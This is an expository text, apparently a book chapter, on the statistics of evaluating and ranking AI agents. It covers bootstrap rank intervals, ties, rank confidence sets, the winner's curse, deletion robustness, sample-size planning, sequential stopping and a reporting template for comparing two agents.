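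*MemRiskBench* (Jiang, Yuan and Li, 2026) ran five small language models on 120 scripted episodes that can expose memory failures, such as leaking one user's data to another. To find out whether a shorter test would give the same ranking, it drew random subsets of 24 episodes and computed the rank correlation between each subset's ranking and the full one. The correlation was 0.733, with a 95 percent interval from −0.05 to 0.97, so some subsets ranked the models in an order unrelated to the full ranking. With five models, even a correlation of 0.7 is not strong evidence of agreement, because a random order reaches it 12 percent of the time.

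Jiang and colleagues redrew the subset 1,000 times but kept the 120 episodes and their recorded results fixed. This interval therefore describes only the variation from picking 24 episodes out of 120, and doesn't show whether the full ranking would stay the same if the benchmark were repeated. Each subset is also part of the full benchmark it is compared with, which raises the correlation.

Their own method for choosing 24 episodes reached a correlation of 0.975. The interval has zero width because the method picks the same episodes every time. It picks them partly for how well they reproduce the ranking of these five models, and this accounts for much of the high correlation.

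### Why ranks are harder than averages

A small change in an agent's average moves its confidence interval slightly, but the agent's rank either stays the same or jumps. In *ProcCtrlBench*, the agents in fourth and fifth place are 0.001 apart and those in eighth and ninth are 0.016 apart, but both gaps count as one rank.

The usual theory of confidence intervals doesn't cover such jumps. *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (Chandra and Xie, 2025) points out that the central limit theorem doesn't apply to ranks because they are whole numbers. Bayesian intervals for ranks can contain the true rank much less often than their stated probability, and they depend heavily on the prior.

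Ranks at the ends of the list can also move in only one direction. A's observed rank is 1, so a resample can only leave it unchanged or make it worse, and A's mean rank of 1.26 has to be above 1. C's mean rank has to be below 3 for the same reason.

### What happens when agents are tied

Hall and Miller (2009) proved in *Using the Bootstrap to Quantify the Authority of an Empirical Ranking* that the ordinary bootstrap of ranks is inconsistent when some of the true averages are equal, meaning it doesn't settle on the right answer however much data the analyst collects. This problem can occur with only two tied agents.

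1. Suppose X and Y both have a true success rate of 70 percent and *n* conversations each. In repeated evaluations, each would come first half the time, so the right answer is 50 percent.
2. In a single evaluation, X leads by *Z* × *s*. Here *s* is the standard error of the difference, and *Z* is a random number from a standard normal distribution, negative if X is behind.
3. As with any two equal agents, X's win share is then Φ(*Z*).
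4. More conversations make *s* smaller, but the win share doesn't depend on *s*. It depends only on *Z*, which is as random with a million conversations as with a hundred.

If *Z* is 1, for example, X leads by 6.5 points with 100 conversations per agent and by 0.65 points with 10,000. In both cases, X ranks first in 84 percent of bootstrap resamples.

The problem grows with the number of tied agents. Hall and Miller worked out a case with five tied agents, in which one agent's average is one standard error above its true value and the other four averages equal their true values. That agent's true mean rank is 3, but its mean rank in the resamples is 1.95. The bootstrap also understates the uncertainty in its rank, giving a variance of 1.4 instead of 2.

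Exact ties are rare, but agents whose true averages differ by about one standard error or less behave much like tied agents. When the gaps are large compared with the standard errors, the bootstrap gives the right ranks. With ties, the bootstrap still identifies which ranks an agent could hold in large samples, but it gets their probabilities wrong. In the table for A, B and C, the fact that all nine frequencies are above zero is therefore more trustworthy than their values.

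### Drawing fewer observations

Hall and Miller studied a remedy that draws only *m* observations for each agent instead of *n*. Smaller resamples vary more, so the standard deviation of the resampled differences rises from *s* to *s*√(*n*/*m*), while the observed lead stays at *Zs*. X then comes first in a fraction Φ(*Z*√(*m*/*n*)) of resamples, which approaches 50 percent as *m*/*n* shrinks. With *Z* = 1, that fraction is 84 percent when *m* = *n*, 69 percent when *m* is a quarter of *n*, and 54 percent when *m* is a hundredth of *n*.

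If the agents truly differ, the better one should still win nearly every resample, which takes a large *m*. The theory therefore requires *m* to grow with *n*, but more slowly. Drawing fewer observations corrects overconfidence about tied agents, but it gives too little confidence about agents that differ slightly. For example, if X were better by one standard error, it would come first in 84 percent of repeats, but with *m* at a hundredth of *n*, its share of resamples would usually stay close to 50 percent.

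Hall and Miller propose choosing *m* by matching the bootstrap's pairwise probabilities to estimates of the true ones. Their formula contains a scaling factor that analysts could reasonably set differently. They suggest that with very many items, showing results for several values of *m* may be better.

They applied the method to 75 schools in New South Wales, ranked by the share of final exams in which students earned a credit. With the ordinary bootstrap, the 95 percent intervals for a school's rank covered more than 14 places on average. Drawing 35.5 percent of each school's exams made these intervals 58 percent longer, and the widest interval then covered 81 percent of all possible ranks.

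This remedy requires drawing a number of conversations that is large but much smaller than the cell size, which is impossible with only five conversations per cell. Drawing two conversations per cell instead of five would lower A's win share over B from 77 to 69 percent, with ties split, and its share over C from about 96 to 87 percent. These figures are a useful sensitivity check, but the theory doesn't guarantee that they are closer to the truth.

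### Resampling agents jointly or separately

An analyst ranking several agents can use one bootstrap draw for all of them or a new draw for each. Hall and Miller examined this choice using data from studies that measure thousands of genes in the same few people. A joint draw selects people and keeps all of each person's measurements together, while separate draws select people again for each gene.

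In Hall and Miller's simulation of 200 weakly correlated variables with 50 observations each, separate draws estimated the distribution of ranks more accurately than joint draws. On real data with 6,319 genes and 30 observations, joint draws gave narrower rank intervals, but their results suggest these intervals were too narrow.

The earlier advice was to draw the same scenarios for every agent, because some scenarios are harder for all of them and that correlation would recur in a repeat of the evaluation. In a small sample, however, two agents' scores can also be correlated by chance, and a shared draw carries that chance correlation into every resample. The benefit of a shared draw usually outweighs this risk when there are dozens of scenarios, but with only four, the chance correlation can dominate, as it did for A and B.

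### Many pairs, many chances to be wrong

A ranking of ten agents involves 10 × 9/2 = 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good, the 95 percent interval for each pair's difference would have a 5 percent chance of excluding zero. The chance that at least one of the 45 intervals excludes zero is about 63 percent, so an evaluator who searches the pairs for significant differences will usually find one even when the agents are equally good.

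The number of comparisons rises further when evaluators also compare agents within separate categories. In *MemRiskBench*, the smallest model passed one of 24 episodes about leaking data and another model passed ten (p = 0.004). But five models make ten pairs, so comparing every pair on five types of risk required 50 tests. Jiang and colleagues applied the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. The smallest corrected p-value was 0.22, so none of the 50 differences was significant.

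A correction like this controls the familywise error rate, the probability of making at least one false claim across all the comparisons. It also makes real differences harder to detect. An evaluator who planned only one comparison before seeing the data, such as a new version against the current one, doesn't need the correction.

### Rank confidence sets

Magne Mogstad, Joseph Romano, Azeem Shaikh and Daniel Wilhelm developed a way to turn pairwise comparisons into a statement about ranks without bootstrapping the ranks themselves. Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024) describe the procedure and provide software for it in *csranks*.

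1. Estimate the difference between every pair of agents and its standard error.
2. Find a multiplier that makes all the intervals correct at the same time. To do this, simulate random errors for all agents from a normal distribution with the estimated variances and covariances, divide each pair's simulated difference by its standard error, and record the largest absolute value. The 95th percentile of many such maxima is the multiplier.
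3. Give each pair an interval of its observed difference plus or minus the multiplier times the standard error.
4. For each agent, count the agents that are clearly better (the whole interval favours them) and those that are clearly worse.
5. If *a* of the *k* agents are clearly better and *b* are clearly worse, the agent's rank lies between *a* + 1 and *k* − *b*.

This range is the agent's rank confidence set. In at least about 95 percent of large evaluations, every interval from step 3 contains its true difference, so the counts in step 4 and the rank confidence sets are all correct. The method also handles ties, because the interval for two tied agents normally includes zero and both keep the ranks they could share.

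The multiplier is about 2.34 for three agents and 3.16 for ten, compared with 1.96 for a single pair. For A, B and C, the table uses the standard errors for the four fixed scenarios, corrected for small cells. The last column shows what the results would be at the same success rates with 20 conversations per cell instead of five.

| Pair | Observed difference | Separate 95% interval | Simultaneous interval | Simultaneous, 20 per cell |
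|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minus B | 10 | −19 to +39 | −24 to +44 | −6 to +26 |
| A minus C | 25 | −5 to +55 | −11 to +61 | +8 to +42 |
| B minus C | 15 | −18 to +48 | −24 to +54 | −3 to +33 |

With five conversations per cell, every interval includes zero. No agent is clearly better or worse than any other, so each has the rank set 1 to 3, and C could still be the best of the three. The frequency table makes this look much less likely, because C ranks first in only 2 percent of resamples.

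With 20 runs per cell, only A and C are clearly different. A has one agent clearly below it and none clearly above, so its rank set is 1 to 2. C's is 2 to 3, and B's is still 1 to 3. A developer could drop C but would have no firm basis for choosing between A and B.

An evaluator who needs only one agent's rank can use a marginal set, which is often narrower because its multiplier covers only the pairs that include that agent. Chetverikov and colleagues also describe a stepwise version, which finds the pairs that are clearly different and then retests the rest with a smaller multiplier. All of these guarantees hold for large samples. With five conversations per cell, the normal approximation is rough, and A's perfect cell still adds nothing to A's standard error.

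The sets of ranks can be wide even when the data set is large. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai, 2026) applied the method to ten language models, using a data set of about 140,000 human votes between pairs of answers. Qwen-Max came first on mathematical prompts, but its set ran from 1 to 7, and six of the ten models had sets that included first place.

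Across ten types of prompt, only two of the 100 sets contained a single rank. One of them put Grok-4 first for highly specific prompts. Avelar Menendez and colleagues present this as clear dominance, but the sets are marginal, so the 95 percent coverage applies to each one separately, for one type of prompt. About five of 100 such sets could miss the true rank, so a result picked out of all 100 deserves some caution.

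### Exact sets for counts

*Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (Bazylik, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) gives rank sets with guaranteed coverage in samples of any size for polls in which each respondent chooses one party. The method compares two parties using only the respondents who chose one of them. If the parties were equally popular, each of these choices would be like a fair coin toss. If 20 of 30 respondents chose the first party, the one-sided p-value is therefore the chance of at least 20 heads in 30 tosses, or 0.049. A Holm correction over all pairs then controls the familywise error rate, and counting each party's clear wins and losses gives its rank set as before.

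In data from the 2019 Australian Election Survey, this exact method gave the Greens in Greater Melbourne a marginal set containing only rank 4, while the bootstrap set ran from 3 to 7. This is surprising because exact methods often give wider sets than approximate ones. Bazylik and colleagues found that the exact method had the largest advantage where few respondents chose some of the parties, which is where the normal approximation is poor. In some other regions, the bootstrap sets were slightly smaller. Their simulations also confirmed that intervals taken directly from bootstrapped ranks do badly when parties are nearly tied.

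The coin-toss calculation fits an agent evaluation in which a judge picks the best of all the agents' answers to a task, but not success counts like those of A, B and C, where each agent has its own conversations and several can succeed. For those counts, the same logic works with Fisher's exact test on each pair, if the analyst ignores the scenarios. A's 16 successes and C's 11 give a two-sided p-value of 0.18, far above the 0.017 that the Holm correction requires for the smallest of three p-values, so every agent's rank set is again 1 to 3.

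### Why the winner's score is too high

The agent that ranks first is usually both good and lucky. Suppose ten agents each have a true success rate of 70 percent and are tested on 20 conversations each. The highest observed success rate among them will be 85 percent on average. With three such agents, it will average about 79 percent. Each agent's observed rate is an unbiased estimate of its true rate, so the bias comes entirely from selecting the highest.

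The bootstrap can roughly estimate this bias for the running example. The resamples treat the observed rates of 80, 70 and 55 percent as the true ones. The winner of a resample scores 81.7 percent on average, but those winners' rates in the original data average only 77.3 percent, so A's 80 percent may be about four points too high. The real bias is probably larger, because chance tends to spread observed averages further apart than the true ones, and the bias is greatest when the agents' true rates are close together.

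Chandra and Xie describe a method by Isaiah Andrews and others that calculates an interval for the winner's score that accounts for its selection as the winner. Partial pooling also helps by moving high scores towards the overall mean. The simplest solution is to run the winner again and report only the scores from the new conversations, since they played no part in choosing it.

### Deleting observations on purpose

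A different kind of check doesn't imitate a repeat of the evaluation but searches for a few observations whose removal would change the ranking.

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applied such a check to Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two language models and vote for the better one. The site ranks the language models with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each a score so that the difference between two scores predicts how often one will beat the other. Huang and colleagues used a linear approximation to estimate how much each vote contributed to the gap between two language models. They then removed the most influential votes, recalculated all the scores and checked whether the order had changed. The recalculation confirms every reversal they report, but their method can miss others.

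Removing two of 57,477 votes (0.003 percent) changed the top model from GPT-4-0125-preview to GPT-4-1106-preview. In both votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to a model ranked below 40th. An unexpected loss like this lowers a model's score more than a loss to a close rival. On MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully designed questions, changing the top model required removing 92 of 3,355 expert votes (2.74 percent).

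Huang and colleagues suggest that expert judges and better questions make MT-bench more robust. Its smaller size also contributes, because the percentage needed to overturn a lead of a given number of standard errors is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. But size explains only a factor of about four, and the two percentages differ by a factor of almost 800. Most of the difference probably comes from how far ahead the leader was. The two GPT-4 versions were so close that a bootstrap would almost certainly have shown a near tie as well.

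A ranking can fail the deletion check even when repeating the evaluation would very likely give the same order. Suppose one agent succeeds in 50,671 of 100,000 conversations and another in 50,000. The lead is three standard errors, so the win share is 99.9 percent. But deleting 1,325 of the second agent's failures, 0.7 percent of all the conversations, would reverse the order. Random variation would almost never remove that many of an agent's failures without removing any of its successes. The deletion check measures how much the result depends on the most influential observations. This matters if some of them could be errors, spam or deliberate manipulation, because the bootstrap treats every observation as genuine and measures only the effect of chance.

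In the running example, deleting three of B's six failures would raise its success rate to 14 of 17, or 82 percent, and put it ahead of A. Any evaluation this small would be similarly fragile, so the number of deletions adds little to a win share of 72 percent. It is still a reason to reread B's failed conversations, since three scoring mistakes or breakdowns of the simulated user would be enough to explain A's lead.

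## Planning the number of conversations and reporting the result

The evaluation of agents A and B had little chance of showing which one is better. If their true success rates are 80 and 70 percent, then with 20 conversations per agent, the 95 percent interval for the difference excludes zero only about 11 percent of the time. An evaluator can calculate this probability before running anything and choose a number of conversations that suits the decision.

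### Starting from the decision

Planning starts with the smallest difference in success rate that would change which agent the developer releases, and the highest rate of risk events they would accept. Only the developer can supply these two numbers. For example, a 2-point lead for A may be enough to choose it if both agents cost the same to run, but may not be if A costs twice as much as B.

*How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (Huang, 2026) recommends setting the smallest difference that matters before looking at any results and allowing three verdicts. The verdict is positive if the observed lead exceeds this threshold and at most 5 percent of bootstrap resamples show a lead at or below it. It is negative in the opposite case and unresolved otherwise. A's lead over B is unresolved even with a threshold of zero, because A ties or loses in 28 percent of the resamples.

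### Conversations needed to compare two agents

Power is the chance that an evaluation detects a real difference, which here means that the 95 percent interval excludes zero. This happens when the observed lead is more than 1.96 standard errors. The observed lead varies around the true one, and 20 percent of the time it falls short by more than 0.84 standard errors. For 80 percent power, the true lead therefore has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. With *n* independent conversations per agent and true success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, this gives

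*n* = 2.80² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/(*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

For rates of 80 and 70 percent, *n* is 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21)/0.01, or about 290 conversations per agent.

| True success rates | Conversations per agent for 80% power | For 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 70% | 60 | 80 |
| 80% and 70% | 290 | 390 |
| 75% and 70% | 1,250 | 1,670 |
| 72% and 70% | 8,080 | 10,810 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many conversations. The same scaling applies to claims that an agent is better by at least some margin. If an agent's true lead is 10 points, showing that it is at least 5 points better requires detecting the 5 points above that threshold, which takes about 1,160 conversations per agent.

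Low power also distorts significant results. With 20 conversations per agent, the observed lead has to be about 27 points for the interval to exclude zero. If the true lead is 10 points, every significant result in A's favour will exaggerate it almost threefold.

Claims about a fixed set of tasks need fewer runs, because differences in task difficulty don't add to the error. In their study of software repair agents, Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that detecting a 2-point improvement with 80 percent power takes about nine passes over the 500 tasks for each agent, or 4,500 runs. The formula for independent conversations gives roughly twice that number. Detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36 passes, or 18,000 runs.

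### Conversations needed to bound a risk

A developer who will accept a risk of at most 1 percent needs 299 conversations without a risk event to bring the exact upper bound from the section on rare events below that limit. A limit of 0.1 percent requires about 3,000 such conversations, and a limit of 5 percent requires 59.

These numbers assume that no event occurs, and a fairly safe agent can easily have one. With a true risk of 0.5 percent, half the limit, an agent has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 299 conversations without an event. Even with a true risk of 0.1 percent, the chance is only 74 percent. The evaluator can instead plan to run 473 conversations and allow one event, which also keeps the upper bound below 1 percent. An agent with a true risk of 0.1 percent then passes 92 percent of the time.

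Comparing two small risks takes far more data. Distinguishing a 1 percent risk from a 2 percent risk with 80 percent power requires about 2,300 conversations per agent.

### New scenarios or more repeats

An evaluator with a fixed budget can write more scenarios or run the existing ones more often. For a claim about other scenarios of the same kind, the variance of A's lead is

*σ*ₛ²/*S* + *σ*_w²/(*Sk*),

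where *S* is the number of scenarios and *k* is the number of runs per agent in each. The first term comes from real differences between scenarios, with *σ*ₛ² as the variance of A's true lead from one scenario to another. The second comes from chance within scenarios, with *σ*_w² as the variance of the difference between one run of A and one run of B. More repeats shrink only the second term, while more scenarios shrink both.

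Suppose *σ*ₛ² is 0.02, so that A's true lead typically varies by 14 points between scenarios, and *σ*_w² is 0.35. The last column of the table is the standard error times the t multiplier for the number of scenarios.

| Design | Conversations per agent | Standard error | Typical margin of a 95% t interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 scenarios, 5 runs each | 20 | 15.0 points | ±48 points |
| 20 scenarios, 1 run each | 20 | 13.6 points | ±28 points |
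| 4 scenarios, 50 runs each | 200 | 8.2 points | ±26 points |
| 20 scenarios, 10 runs each | 200 | 5.2 points | ±11 points |
| 200 scenarios, 1 run each | 200 | 4.3 points | ±8 points |

Spreading 20 conversations over 20 scenarios instead of four lowers the standard error only slightly, but it makes the interval much narrower because 20 scenario differences give a far better estimate of the standard error. The result is almost as precise as one from 200 conversations in four scenarios. With four scenarios, the standard error cannot fall below 7.1 points, however many times the evaluator repeats each one. Detecting a 10-point lead with 80 percent power requires a standard error of 3.6 points, which takes at least 16 scenarios.

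Repeats are worthwhile when new scenarios are expensive. The same power takes 290 scenarios with one run each or 71 scenarios with five runs each, so five repeats save 219 scenarios and cost 65 more conversations per agent. The cheapest number of runs per scenario is

*k* = √[(*σ*_w²/*σ*ₛ²) × (cost of a new scenario/cost of one run by each agent)].

If the two costs are equal, this gives about four runs. If a scenario costs ten times as much, it gives about 13.

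Repeats are also necessary when the claim covers only a fixed set of scenarios, since there are no others to add. A developer who wants to act on a single scenario's result needs repeats of that scenario. One run per cell can't separate chance from real differences between scenarios.

### Indeed's simulation of inputs and repeats

Engineers at Indeed, the job search company, simulated a language model that sorts inputs into four categories with a true accuracy of 70 percent. For each combination of the number of inputs and runs per input, they generated 2,000 data sets and drew 5,000 resamples from each, keeping all runs of an input together. They measured the width of the 95 percent intervals and how often the intervals contained the true accuracy.

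| Inputs | Runs per input | Total runs | Average interval width | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 12.7 points | 96.0% |
| 200 | 2 | 400 | 9.0 points | 95.0% |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 9.0 points | 95.2% |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 5.9 points | 95.2% |
| 400 | 5 | 2,000 | 4.2 points | 95.8% |

With 400 runs in total, using 200 inputs instead of 400 made almost no difference. This result depends on how similar the simulated inputs were. The correlation *ρ* between two runs of the same input was only about 0.025, so a second run provided nearly as much information as a new input.

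The engineers found a much wider range of *ρ* in real data. They gave five models mathematics and biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, asking each question five times with an instruction to reason step by step and five times without it. The *ρ* for the instruction's effect on accuracy ranged from about 0 to 0.89. In mathematics, using five runs per question instead of one narrowed the interval by only 3 percent for Gemma 3 12B (*ρ* = 0.89), but by 54 percent for Qwen 3 8B (*ρ* = 0.02).

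Indeed recommends starting with three or five runs per input, partly to estimate *ρ* and find out whether more runs would help. This is sensible for a team with hundreds of inputs, but a team with four scenarios should write more scenarios before adding runs.

The simulation also shows why an analyst should average repeated runs instead of taking a majority vote. If each run is correct 70 percent of the time, the majority of three independent runs is correct 78 percent of the time. A vote therefore measures a different and usually higher accuracy than that of a single run, which is appropriate only if the product will also run the agent several times and vote. In the simulation, only 6.7 percent of the intervals built from the most common of three answers contained the true accuracy of a single run.

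### How quickly results settle in practice

Evaluators can also check how much their results would have changed with less data. *ReasonBENCH* does this for language models on six benchmarks. The median width of its 95 percent intervals was about 5 points with three runs, 3.2 with ten and 1.9 with 30. The width at 30 runs is close to the 1.8 points (3.2/√3) expected from the square root rule. The figure for three runs is probably too low, given the small-sample problems described earlier.

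A run in *ReasonBENCH* is a complete pass over a benchmark of 50 to 109 problems, so three runs contain at least 150 answers. Three conversations per cell would give much wider intervals.

Its power analysis gives nine as the number of runs needed to show that the results are too noisy for a certain test, not the number needed to compare two systems. If the standard deviation between runs is 4 points, as the analysis assumes, detecting a 5-point difference with 90 percent power takes about 15 runs per system. The study used 30 runs, which is more than enough for that.

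In *CompanionBench*, Liu, Chai and colleagues (2026) tested 28 chatbots on emotional support, each in 500 conversations with simulated users in Chinese and 500 in English. They drew 100 random samples of conversations at each of several smaller sizes and compared the resulting rankings with the ranking from the full set. In English, the average rank correlation was 0.971 with 100 conversations per chatbot, 0.987 with 200 and 0.993 with 300. They conclude that about 200 conversations are enough for the overall ranking.

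With a correlation of 0.987 among 28 chatbots, each one still typically moves by about one place. The correlation is high partly because the chatbots differ so much, with English scores from 4.3 to 8.3 on a ten-point scale. Comparing samples with the full set they came from also raises it, as with *MemRiskBench*. A stable ranking doesn't guarantee a clear winner, since the top three in English are too close to separate even with all 500 conversations.

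Some abilities need more data because few conversations call for them. For example, challenging a user's view in a supportive way was relevant in only about 20 percent of a typical chatbot's conversations. The ranking for this ability needed at least 300 conversations to become stable, and only about 60 of those would involve it. Evaluators should therefore plan for the number of conversations in which a behaviour could occur. If customers ask for someone else's address in one conversation out of ten, 299 conversations provide only about 30 tests of whether the agent will reveal it.

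Huang found that the share of a benchmark needed to reach the same verdict as the full benchmark varies greatly between benchmarks. He replayed completed results in random order and looked for the point where the partial data gave few wrong verdicts, covered all groups of tasks and left at most 25 percent of comparisons unresolved. With a threshold of zero, this took 15 percent of the tasks in AppWorld, a test of agents that operate apps, and 90 percent of those in SWE-bench Verified. After a quarter of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, wrong verdicts were rare, but 94 percent of comparisons were still unresolved, so the low error rate may simply reflect how seldom the method reached a verdict.

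Running the cheapest tasks first was a poor way to save money. On tau-bench, a customer service benchmark, the cheapest quarter of the tasks made up only 11.5 percent of the cost, but these tasks never covered the three subject areas in the right proportions and led to several wrong verdicts.

### Adding runs after seeing the result

An evaluator who keeps adding conversations and rechecking an unresolved result until the interval excludes zero will declare too many winners. When two agents are equally good, a single check produces a false winner 5 percent of the time. With equally spaced checks, the chance of at least one false winner rises to about 8 percent after two checks, 14 percent after five and 19 percent after ten. With no limit on the number of checks, a false winner is eventually certain.

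The bootstrap can't correct this. Every resample has the same number of conversations as the finished study, whereas a repeat of the study might have stopped earlier or later.

Risk bounds have the same weakness. Suppose an evaluator plans to run 299 conversations but, after seeing one event, extends the test to 473, where one event is acceptable. The extension gives an agent with a true risk of 1 percent a second way to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5 percent to 7.6 percent.

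Rerunning only some conversations can bias the result. If an agent succeeds 70 percent of the time and the evaluator gives every failed conversation a second try, the reported success rate will be about 91 percent. Rerunning a scenario with surprising failures is a good way to investigate them, but those runs don't belong in the comparison.

The simplest safeguard is to fix the number of conversations in advance and analyse them once. Indeed's engineers give the same advice for studies that aim at a firm conclusion. If the result is inconclusive, the evaluator can plan a new study and analyse its conversations separately. A small pilot can help set the sample size, as long as its conversations are excluded from the final analysis.

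An evaluator who wants to look at the results before all the conversations have been run can fix the number of checks in advance and divide the 5 percent error rate among them. With two checks, each would use a 97.5 percent interval instead of a 95 percent one.

Sequential methods allow any number of checks. *CELEUS* (2026), a method for evaluating language models with fewer test questions, uses them because ordinary intervals can fail when an evaluator keeps checking the data and decides when to stop. Testing by betting, one such method, could work as follows for A and B.

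1. Before running anything, pair each conversation of A with one of B in the same scenario. Start with a stake of 1.
2. After each pair, leave the stake unchanged if both agents succeeded or both failed. If only A succeeded, multiply the stake by 1.5. If only B succeeded, multiply it by 0.5.
3. Conclude that A is better if the stake ever reaches 20.

If the agents are equally good, gains and losses are equally likely and the expected stake stays at 1. The probability that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, no matter how often the evaluator looks. But this method requires stronger evidence than a one-sided sign test on a fixed number of pairs. A would have to win eight decisive pairs in a row for the stake to reach 20, while the sign test requires only five.

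*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares how soon several betting methods stop on simulated data. These methods must bet on independent units, just as a bootstrap must resample independent units. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), a test of whether models can read price charts, therefore bets on whole episodes when the scores within an episode depend on one another.

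Another approach is to stop when the estimate is precise enough, regardless of which agent is ahead. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes *optstop*, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops testing when a Bayesian interval becomes narrower than a chosen width or has almost stopped narrowing. In nine trials of about 2,000 planned runs each, it would have saved between 57 and 97 percent of the runs. The shortened results differed from the full ones by an average of 0.6 points on a 100-point scale.

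Stopping once the interval is narrow enough is safer than stopping once there is a winner, but it can still introduce some bias. Intervals for success rates are narrower near 0 and 100 percent, so a chance streak of successes or failures can end the test early. For scores below 1 percent, *optstop* treats the interval as five times wider than it is, to reduce the risk of stopping before a rare event appears. None of the nine main trials had a score low enough to trigger this rule, though Pilditch tested it separately.

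Some Bayesian analysts see no harm in repeated checks, because a posterior probability depends on the prior and the data, not on the reason for stopping. They are right if the prior is realistic. But a team that uses a flat prior when most of its variants are nearly identical will declare too many winners if it stops whenever the posterior probability looks high.

### A report for A and B

A useful report lets readers check the result and apply their own standards. The template below uses the claim about the four fixed scenarios as an example. In this example, the developer chose 10 points as the smallest difference that matters and 1 percent as the highest tolerable risk before running the evaluation.

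| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Performance of A and B in these four scenarios |
| Conversations | 5 per agent in each scenario, 20 per agent; number fixed in advance; none excluded or rerun |
| Successes by scenario | A: 4, 5, 3, 4 (16 of 20); B: 4, 4, 3, 3 (14 of 20) |
| Weights | One quarter for each scenario |
| Resampling unit | Whole conversations, drawn separately within each cell |
| Resamples | 10,000 |
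| Difference in success rate | A ahead by 10 points; 95% interval −19 to +39, corrected for small cells |
| Win share | A ahead 72%, tie 11%, B ahead 17%, before the small-cell correction |
| Risk events | A: 0 of 20, exact 95% upper bound 13.9%; B: 4 of 20, exact 95% upper bound 40.1% |
| Verdict on success | Unresolved |
| Verdict on risk | A against B: unresolved (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.106); A against the 1% limit: unresolved; B is above the limit (exact 95% lower bound 7.1%) |

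A counts as better on success if the whole interval lies above zero and worse if the whole interval lies below zero. Otherwise, the comparison is unresolved. An unresolved result doesn't mean the agents are equal, since this interval includes leads of more than 10 points for either agent. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a set of experiments on small coding agents, reports such results as "no difference was detected" because its experiments were too small to show equality.

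A developer with only these data might be tempted to write:

> A outperformed B with 72 percent confidence and proved safe, with a risk rate of zero.

This sentence misreads the win share as confidence in the ranking and treats the absence of observed events as proof of safety. An accurate version would be:

> In the four scenarios tested, A succeeded in 16 of 20 conversations and B in 14 of 20, a difference too small to show which agent is better (95 percent interval for A's lead: −19 to +39 points). A had no risk events, but its true risk could be as high as 13.9 percent.
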